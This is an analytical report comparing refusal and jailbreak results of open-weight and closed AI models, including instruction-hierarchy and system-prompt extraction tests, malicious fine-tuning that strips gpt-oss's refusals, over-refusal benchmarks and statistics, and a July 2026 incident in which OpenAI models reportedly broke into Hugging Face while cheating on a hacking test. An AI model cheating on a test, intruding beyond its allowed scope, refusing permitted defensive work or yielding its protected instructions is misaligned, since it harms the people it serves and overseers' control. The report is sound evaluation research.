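Chen and colleagues interpreted their agent-hijacking results as a gap between open and closed models, but the larger gap was between Anthropic's models and everyone else's. Comparing open and closed models from one company avoids confusing these two gaps, because the company has one policy on what its models should refuse and often uses the same staff, data and training methods for both. OpenAI, for example, trained its open-weight gpt-oss models with techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3. It also reused the filters that had removed weapons-related material from GPT-4o's training data. Google's public summary of the training data for Gemma 4, its open-weight family, differs only slightly from the summary for the closed Gemini 3 Pro family, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4*.

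Developers mostly publish the weights of smaller models and keep their strongest ones closed, so a developer's open and closed models differ in size and ability, and often in base model and release date. The closed model may also run behind filters. A developer may train its open models to a different standard. Meta, for example, said it wanted developers using its Llama models to tailor safety to their own uses. If a company does less safety training because it plans to release the weights, the resulting gap is an effect of openness, and the comparison should include it. Testers should try to remove the effects of differences in size or age, which openness doesn't cause.

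### gpt-oss against o4-mini

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them mainly with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model. On reasoning and coding tests, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, so the two are well matched in ability.

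OpenAI tested refusals with two sets of requests for content that its policies forbid, and a language model graded whether each answer was unsafe. On the older set, every model gave acceptable answers at least 94% of the time in every category. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results because recent models score too close to perfect for the test to show progress. OpenAI designed the newer set, Production Benchmarks, to be harder, with longer conversations that resemble real use. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in five of the 11 Production Benchmarks categories and the unweighted average of all 11.

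| Category | gpt-oss-120b (open) | gpt-oss-20b (open) | o4-mini (closed) | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 16.8% | 18.1% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Extremism | 6.8% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Non-violent illicit advice | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| Violent illicit advice | 18.3% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 36.7% |
| Self-harm instructions | 9.0% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 26.5% |
| Average of 11 categories | 11.8% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 18.8% |

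The larger gpt-oss model did better than o4-mini in nine categories, tied in one and did worse only in violent illicit advice, where it trailed by 2.8 points. In its commentary, OpenAI mentions a shortfall in that category only for the smaller model. On average, both open models gave fewer unsafe answers than either closed model. This may be partly because the open models were newer than the closed ones, and OpenAI had probably improved its safety training by then.

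OpenAI named its jailbreak test after StrongREJECT but graded it differently, recording whether answers broke its policies without rating how useful they were. The test inserted known jailbreaks into requests from the refusal tests. Averaged over four categories, 1.4% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of gpt-oss-20b's and 1.8% of o4-mini's. Neither open model differed from o4-mini by more than two points in any category. Differences this small are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. Even with 500 prompts in a category, a rate of 2% would have a Wilson interval of about 1% to 4%.

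OpenAI also doesn't specify whether it tested o4-mini with any filters. Filters could only have lowered o4-mini's rate of unsafe answers, so the open models' trained refusals worked about as well as o4-mini's refusals combined with any filters.

Good results against known jailbreaks don't show how the models would compare under attacks that adapt to their replies. Cisco ran such attacks on gpt-oss-20b but did not run the same prompts on o4-mini. Comparisons with later closed models are also inconclusive, because CAISI published no separate rates for gpt-oss, and because Chen and colleagues tuned their attacks on a close relative of GPT-5.2.

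### The instruction hierarchy

A company's standing instructions to a model may conflict with a user's request, for instance when the user asks for information the company wants kept private. OpenAI's rule for resolving such conflicts, the instruction hierarchy, ranks messages by source, with the system message at the top, followed by the developer's message, the user's message, the model's own earlier output and tool output. For gpt-oss, the company hosting the model can write the system message, and a developer building an application on that service can write the developer message. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one.

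OpenAI tested the rule by having users try to override instructions ranked above theirs. The table shows how often each model gave way.

| What the model had to protect from the user | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the system message | 16.8% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| A phrase it could say only if a secret condition was met | 22.0% | 36.1% | 8.3% |
| A phrase forbidden by the system message | 8.8% | 20.7% | 6.3% |
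| A phrase forbidden by the developer message | 9.1% | 33.9% | 8.8% |
| A password in the system message | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| A password in the developer message | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

OpenAI concludes that the gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini and says it doesn't know why. Most of the larger model's shortfall is in the top two rows. It revealed its system message 24 times as often as o4-mini, but on the four phrase and password tests it was at most 2.5 points worse, and on one of them it was better. The smaller model also did badly on the phrase tests, which suggests that size plays a part. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model kept its system message secret more often than the larger one did.

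If users find a new jailbreak, a company that hosts gpt-oss for other people may try to block it with a line in the system message, but OpenAI warns that this may work less well on gpt-oss than on o4-mini. OpenAI points out that developers can also train the open models further to resist jailbreaks they encounter. Only open weights give developers this option in full, but it takes more work than editing a system message.

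The hierarchy does not restrict a person who runs a private copy, because that person writes the system message. It protects the operator from users, and users from instructions hidden in tool output. For example, a model that always followed it would ignore an order planted in an email it was reading. But all six tests involve a conflict between a user message and a system or developer message, so they do not measure agent hijacking, even though OpenAI calls one of them "prompt injection hijacking".

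### What the weights can do without refusals

Refusal tests evaluate a model as its developer released it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm gpt-oss-120b could do after an attacker had retrained it. OpenAI considered their results when it decided to release the model.

The researchers simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first gave gpt-oss extra training that rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its score on a set of graduate-level science questions held steady. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing, specialist data and practice exercises. They call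 this process malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the researchers compared the result with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also tested three open-weight models on biology, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past these models' refusals, and did not fine-tune them.

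The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, although on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the released gpt-oss. Fine-tuning made little difference on the hacking tests, where no version of gpt-oss beat o3 and none of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

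Refusal tests don't measure what a model can do after extra training. One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the researchers put the expert baseline at about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored approximately 0% because it refused every question, so a refusal test would have rated it perfectly safe. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline.

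A refusal rate estimates how often someone who can only send prompts will get help. Tests after malicious fine-tuning estimate how much the model could help someone who has removed its refusals, which is realistic when the weights are open. The best protection for an open model is therefore not having dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's released gpt-oss never refused any of the researchers' hacking exercises, and its closed o3 almost never did. GLM-5.2 also never refused CAISI's exploit tasks a year later.

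As a precaution, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini in the same way and found that the two models had similar biology scores relative to their general ability, so the reduction had no substantial effect. That seems to conflict with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found filtering training data highly effective against harmful retraining. The results may differ because OpenAI reduced these datasets instead of removing them.

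The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated the worst that those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that releasing it added little risk. But they used little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that would allow the release. It asked SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

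The estimate also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers of open models should state their assumptions about attackers before testing, since they can't reverse a release. Wallace and colleagues stated theirs. A less skilled person could probably still remove the refusals, or download a copy with them already removed, but could not easily do the specialist training.

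Wallace and colleagues also warn about comparing each release only with the models already available. Each new open model might be slightly more capable than the last, so a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to add much risk.

### Gemma and Gemini

Google has both a leading open-weight family, Gemma, and a leading closed one, Gemini, but its published benchmark results don't make them easy to compare. The table in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* compares the model with other Gemma 4 models and the older Gemma 3 27B, but not with any Gemini model.

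Independent tests provide limited evidence. In Cisco's two studies, multi-turn attacks succeeded almost three times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Gemma 3 1B, but the prompts differed and the Gemma model was very small. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that Gemini's trained refusals are stronger than Gemma's.

Filters also complicate the comparison. Google publishes some of its filters as separate models, which anyone running Gemma has to install themselves. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes one with 4 billion parameters, which Google recommends for checking the images a model receives or generates.

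### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta's models should make a closer pair, because Meta distilled one from the other. Muse Spark is a closed model that powers the Meta AI assistant. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model for agents that run on personal computers, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Glimmer learned partly from Muse Spark's outputs, then went through its own safety training, which used examples of correct behaviour and rewards that penalised policy violations.

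Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports two safety tests but compares Muse Glimmer only with similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba.

| Model | Developer | Hijacking attacks that succeeded | Privacy violations | Needed information shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 28.4% | 26.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 25.6% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 40.3% | 53.4% | 66.9% |

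The hijacking test is a version of AgentDojo that Meta calls Siren AgentDojo. The privacy test, CI Memories, checks whether a model handling someone's affairs passes on only the personal information that a task requires. Gemma had the fewest violations but also shared the least needed information, so it may have had fewer violations partly because it shared less overall. Qwen shared only slightly more needed information than Muse Glimmer but had twice as many violations, which is a clearer difference in behaviour.

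Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published a month earlier, reports that hijacking attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, 0.7% of the time. This rate can't be validly compared with Muse Glimmer's 28.4%, which is about 40 times as high, because the two tests have different names and may have used different attacks, and attack design can easily change a hijacking rate by that much. The two sets of results also have no model in common, so they don't show whether one test was harder.

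Meta could have made the comparison itself by testing Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Glimmer on one shared benchmark. It tested Muse Spark 1.1 with and without its filters, and the 0.7% figure comes from the model with no system-level defences, the same condition in which people download Muse Glimmer.

The same report shows how much a closed model can change between releases. Meta ran a jailbreak test called StrongREJECT v2 on five closed models. Attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time on Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.5% of the time on version 1.1. The newer version also refused fewer harmless requests on one test (4.8%, down from 8.0%), so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. Hijacking rates on AgentDojo dropped from 11.9% to 0.7%. A comparison between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark would therefore depend heavily on which version of Spark the tester picked. Meta's card does not specify which version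 Meta distilled.

Meta used one group of tests on both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.1, though they measure scientific knowledge, not refusals. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card from a company that repackages open models, gives the scores for Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives them for that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores allow a rough comparison of open and closed models from both Meta and Google.

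| Test | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 50.6% | 46.2% | 41.5% | 53.2% |
| Human pathogens | 54.0% | 62.9% | 52.3% | 61.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 43.5% | 44.6% | 37.0% | 52.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 85.9% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 89.0% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 80.5% | 86.3% | 75.2% | 87.0% |
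| Laboratory protocols | 75.8% | 88.9% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 71.9% |

The closed models are ahead by about five points at Google and ten at Meta. These gaps are small given that the open models run on a single consumer graphics card, and Google's open Gemma 4 beat its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro in molecular biology. Meta published its scores in separate documents, so some of the test conditions may have differed. The abilities these tests measure remain after someone removes a model's refusals, though high scores don't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon.

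Meta judged the risk acceptable because Muse Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark. It tested Muse Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk, but inferred its ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of the stronger Muse Spark 1.0. Those ratings are a reasonable upper limit on what Muse Glimmer can do, but they don't show how easily someone could misuse its abilities, because people who download Muse Glimmer don't have to get past Meta's filters as Muse Spark's users do.

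Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta promised in August to release an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. If that version has the same parameters as the hosted model, testers could isolate the effect of Meta's filters by testing the model with and without them.

Alibaba also keeps some of its Qwen models closed and releases the weights of others. Cisco, Gray Swan and Meta have each tested Qwen models, but only open-weight ones, so their results can't show how Alibaba's open-weight and closed models compare.

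### How large the gap is

Of these pairs, only gpt-oss and o4-mini have refusal and jailbreak results on a common scale. The table compares the gaps within this pair to those between releases and between developers. Each row uses a different test, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Models compared | Main difference | Test | Rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | Open or closed | OpenAI, known jailbreaks | 1.4% and 1.8% | 0.4 points |
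| gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | Open or closed | OpenAI, hard forbidden requests | 11.8% and 17.4% | 5.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | Open or closed | OpenAI, user overrides a conditional rule | 22.0% and 8.3% | 13.7 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.0 | Release | Meta, StrongREJECT v2 | 0.5% and 25.2% | 24.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Developer, both closed | Meta, StrongREJECT v2 | 0.5% and 51.0% | 50.5 points |
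| gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Large 2 | Developer, both open | Cisco, multi-turn attacks | 39.7% and 92.8% | 53.1 points |

The gaps between developers are several times larger than those between OpenAI's open and closed models, and they appear among both closed and open models. Only the conditional-rule result clearly favours o4-mini, and the open model did better on hard forbidden requests. The 0.4-point gap is the least informative because both models resisted nearly all of the known jailbreaks, which left little room for a difference.

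This estimate of the gap within a developer comes only from OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI is also unusual among developers of open models because it had years of experience training closed models to refuse and applied the same methods to gpt-oss. Its results are good evidence that a developer can give an open-weight model refusals about as strong as those of a closed model of similar ability. They are weaker evidence about what most developers do, and they don't cover the filters that only a host can run or the retraining that only open weights allow.

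## Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would pass nearly every refusal test described so far, but it would be useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues pointed out in *XSTest* (2023). Real models also refuse some harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gave 32 models harmful and harmless prompts and ranked them by how often they refused each kind. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order, so models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests can therefore come from good judgement or from a general reluctance to answer.

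### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

Models seldom refuse everyday questions, so testers use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 by hand, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance. Some use a violent word innocently, as in killing a computer process, and others ask about crimes in video games or about historical events. The researchers decided what was safe and chose prompts that hardly anyone would dispute. They also made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, to identify models that answer everything. Three of the researchers then read the models' answers and separated full refusals from partial ones.

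Cui and colleagues automatically generated 80,000 prompts that were meant to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrote each one as five such prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each prompt as safe or unsafe by majority vote. If they rejected a prompt, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt was restored if the three models classified the answer as safe.

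Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter on which prompts were harmless, but dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other voters. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hardest prompts. Part of that rate may reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmless, since it had no vote. Cui and colleagues point out, however, that Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 also showed a high over-refusal rate for Claude 3.

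The vote was about as accurate as human experts (93% against 94%), but it passed 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful, or about 1,450 in a set of 80,000. These errors matter most in OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of about 1,300 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Harmful prompts are the most likely to be refused by several models, so a model may be right to refuse some of the "harmless" prompts in this subset.

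Later test sets handle doubtful cases in different ways. PHTest (2024), a set of prompts generated to target particular models, puts controversial prompts in a separate group. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ in little but the protein. A prompt is harmless if the protein is human and has no biosecurity flag, borderline if it comes from certain dangerous pathogens, and dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) if it comes from an agent on an official list of the most dangerous ones or has a toxin label. Anyone can apply the rule and get the same label, but the label depends on the organism and not on what the user wants. A request to design a molecule that binds to a tuberculosis protein counts as borderline, although drug researchers do this routinely.

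### Results from 2023 to 2026

The early results are dated, but they showed no simple split between open and closed models. On XSTest's safe prompts in 2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 fully refused 38% and partly refused another 22%. The open-weight Mistral 7B fully refused 0.8%, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. But Mistral also complied with even the worst of the unsafe prompts, while GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. System prompts also had a large effect. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals of safe prompts to 14%, and adding a safety prompt to Mistral raised its full refusals to 9.6%.

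On OR-Bench-Hard in 2024, open-weight models refused between 3% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 96% (Llama 2 70B) of the prompts, and closed models between 7% (GPT-4o) and nearly 100% (Claude 2.1). Meta's models refused far less with each generation, while refusals by Google's closed models rose from 10% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues warn that the way they selected the hard prompts amplifies these rates.

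The newest figures on the general tests cover only closed models. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of persuasion, Jordan (2026) first sent prompts from ten public sets to six models in August 2026. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives results for four of the models. Except in the filter column, the rates cover only refusals that the model itself wrote.

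| Test | Prompts | Opus 5, blocked by filter | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest, harmless group | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| EVOREFUSE (2025) | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 11.9% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (2025) | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
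| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 313 | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% |

None of the six models refused more than seven of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so XSTest no longer separates them, but FalseReject still does. Haiku 4.5 refused the largest shares of both harmful and harmless prompts in the table, the same trade-off Cui and colleagues found two years earlier.

Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, but Anthropic's filter caused almost three quarters of those failures. Filters can improve a closed model's results on harmful requests, but here the filter makes Opus 5 look more over-cautious than the model is without it. Separating the filter's effect from the model's is harder for harmful prompts, because nobody knows how Opus 5 would have answered the ones the filter stopped.

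Jordan also found phrase matching unreliable. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model tends to refuse conversationally.

### Open and closed models on the same prompts

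In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 open and closed models the same prompts five times each, and three judge models graded the answers. They also wrote 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse, because each had an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. The table covers 13 of the models. Its last column subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

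| Model | Weights | Harmless prompts refused | Overtly harmful prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91.5% | 100% | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 57.9% | 100% | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 3.8% | 96.0% | 92.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3.0% | 100% | 97.0 |
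| Qwen3 Next 80B | open | 2.6% | 48.0% | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | open | 0.4% | 89.3% | 88.9 |
| GLM-5 | open | 0.4% | 73.3% | 72.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | closed | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

The median refusal rate on harmless prompts in this test was about 18% for the ten closed models and 0.4% for the nine open ones, but the pattern doesn't hold across developers. The four Anthropic models, all closed, refused 32% to 77% of the prompts. Of the other six closed models, only GPT-5.5 refused more than 5%. Kimi K2.6, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, refused the most of all 19 models.

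Two closed models, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the best results on both harmless and harmful prompts, with NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron close behind. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused almost no harmless prompts, but each also refused only one of 75 harmful attempts, so their low over-refusal rates are little evidence of good judgement.

The sample is small. Weidener and colleagues treat the five answers to each prompt as separate trials, but a model tends to answer the same prompt the same way each time. If each of the 47 harmless prompts counts as one trial, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate runs from about 63% to 86% for Opus 4.7 and from about 21% to 48% for Opus 4.6. The rise between the two versions is still clear, but it brought no gain on the dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

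Several of the refusal rates may reflect the service that hosts the model, not the model itself. Weidener and colleagues reached every model through public APIs, and 99.8% of the Claude refusals fell under a single reason, safety policy. They interpret this as a sign of filtering or stock refusals and treat the result as a property of Anthropic's service. Kimi refused nearly everything in one test, but when CAISI ran Kimi K2.6 on its own servers, it answered sensitive biology questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. The two tests used different questions, but a filter at the company hosting Kimi could also explain the difference.

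In a smaller trial of four alternative system prompts, changing the prompt moved refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from other companies, but by at most 7 points for two Claude models. All of the testing was in biology, where some closed providers run specialised filters. Weidener and colleagues work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had met such refusals in their own work. Similar refusals occur in cybersecurity, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused too many of the exploit tasks in SaferAI's test to finish it.

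*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark of 263 pairs of agent tasks, in which the agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other. Eleven closed models and six open-weight models were about equally accurate when they should act, but the closed models were 9.4 points more accurate when they should hold back. This suggests that the closed models' extra caution on the benchmark did not make them less accurate on ordinary tasks. Holding back includes more than refusing harmful requests, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals.

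Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning made the model used to teach Beam, an open-weight model, refuse 8.3% more harmful requests and answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones, in relative terms. The next training stage partly reversed both changes. In an early experiment, Reflection increased the size of the teaching model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the same safety data. Refusals of harmless requests fell by almost half, while the model's score on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. A more capable model may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which would give developers of large models an advantage whether or not they release the weights.

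### Weighing the two errors

Suppose testers give two models 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Model A wrongly answers 5 harmful prompts and refuses 30 harmless ones, while model B wrongly answers 20 harmful prompts and refuses 2 harmless ones.

Which model is better depends on how bad each error is. Let a harmful answer cost H times as much as a needless refusal. The total costs are then

A: 5H + 30  B: 20H + 2.

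Model A is better if 15H exceeds 28, meaning a harmful answer is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless refusal. Most people would probably agree that it is at least twice as bad, so on these numbers they would choose model A.

But half of all real requests aren't harmful. If a share π of requests is harmful, model A is better only when

0.15 × π × H > 0.28 × (1 − π).

| Share of requests that are harmful | H above which model A is better |
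|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 1% | 185 |
| 0.1% | 1,865 |

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, model A would refuse 150 more harmful requests than model B, but also 27,720 more harmless ones. Of model A's refusals, 3% would be correct, compared with 29% of model B's. A needless refusal does about as much harm whether the question is about insults or viruses, but a harmful answer about viruses can do far more damage than one about insults. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer model A for biology and model B for most other subjects.

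The table overstates the case against model A, however, because the harmless prompts in these tests are designed to look harmful. If only one harmless request in 100 resembled them, and both models answered all the others, the threshold at 1% harmful traffic would fall from 185 to about 1.8. Over-refusal tests can't settle the choice between the models without an estimate of how common such requests are, and none of these benchmarks provides one.

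Weidener and colleagues summarise the two errors with Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. Model A scores 0.65 and model B 0.78. The index gives the two error rates equal weight, which assumes that answering a harmful request is worse than refusing a harmless one by exactly the factor by which harmful requests are rarer. Their own J scores also count refusals of dual-use prompts as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research, so the table of 13 models above uses the 15 overtly harmful requests instead.

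### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

AI providers' guardrails hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while it was investigating a cyberattack. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an intrusion by a swarm of autonomous AI agents. To reconstruct the attack, staff used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. They estimate that using AI let them finish in hours what would usually take days.

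According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models that blocked the work were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face has not named them. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) presents the episode as a contrast between American guardrails and a Chinese model. Where the model came from probably mattered less than who ran it, since an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would also have run without a provider's filter.

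One can read the case as evidence that closed providers' filters are too strict. Hugging Face was the victim and was studying an attack that had already happened, and the refusals protected nobody. Hugging Face noted in its disclosure that the attacker obeyed no usage policy. Defenders are at a disadvantage if only attackers can use the best models, and they have little time to find a replacement in an emergency.

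The other reading is that some defenders will be refused if models withhold help that attackers could also use. A criminal could submit the same commands and claim to be investigating a breach. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to work with exploits, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also worried CAISI. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers.

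On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' guardrails for the test, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). The attacker was therefore neither a jailbroken public model nor a downloaded one, so the case doesn't show that filters on public services fail to stop attackers. It also doesn't show how often these filters block defenders or how many attacks they prevent, and nobody has published those figures.

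OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their strongest hacking models, which could spare defenders such refusals, but a company would need to be approved before it is attacked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises against assuming that incident-response tools will work on real attack material. A security team can check this before it needs the tools.

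## Low refusal rates by policy and by failed training

In the biology test by Weidener and colleagues, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only one of 75 overtly harmful requests. Such a result could reflect a permissive policy, in which the developer trains in few refusals and lets whoever deploys the model decide what it should refuse. It could also reflect failed training, in which the developer wanted refusals but they are missing or easy to get past. A developer may also have paid little attention to refusals, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from a permissive policy.

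Someone who wants harmful help gets it whether the developer chose a low refusal rate or the safety training failed. The difference matters more to companies that build products on the model. A company that picks a deliberately permissive model knows it has to add its own instructions and filters, but if the training failed, the company may be relying on refusals that don't work.

### What developers say they want refused

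The French company Mistral AI has treated refusals as optional since 2023. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) includes a four-sentence system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content, for users who want to "optionally enforce output constraints". Mistral AI's documentation page *Moderation* offers the same prompt as a setting that deployers can switch on.

Mistral has since relied more on filters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments" and announces the release of the filter used in the company's own chat assistant. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains how deployers can set the filter's thresholds for each request or switch off whole categories. In August 2026 Mistral added Shieldstral, a filter model with no fixed policy. ROOST, which runs a community for safety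 models, reports that operators write their own rules as plain questions and can change them by editing a sentence. Testers who download Mistral's weights and run them alone measure none of these safeguards.

Nous Research, which makes its Hermes models by further training other companies' open-weight models, presents low refusal rates as a selling point. Its *Hermes 4 14B* model card describes the model as "aligned to you" and helpful "without censorship". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefusalBench, a test that rewards this behaviour and is unrelated to the biology benchmark of the same name. It has 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A model scores points for answering, except in three categories (harm to minors, human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), where it scores points for refusing.

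Nous intentionally trained Hermes 4 405B and Hermes 4 14B to refuse less than the models it built them from. The 405B model scored 43.2 with its reasoning mode off, against 21.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The 14B model scored 39.9, against 23.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

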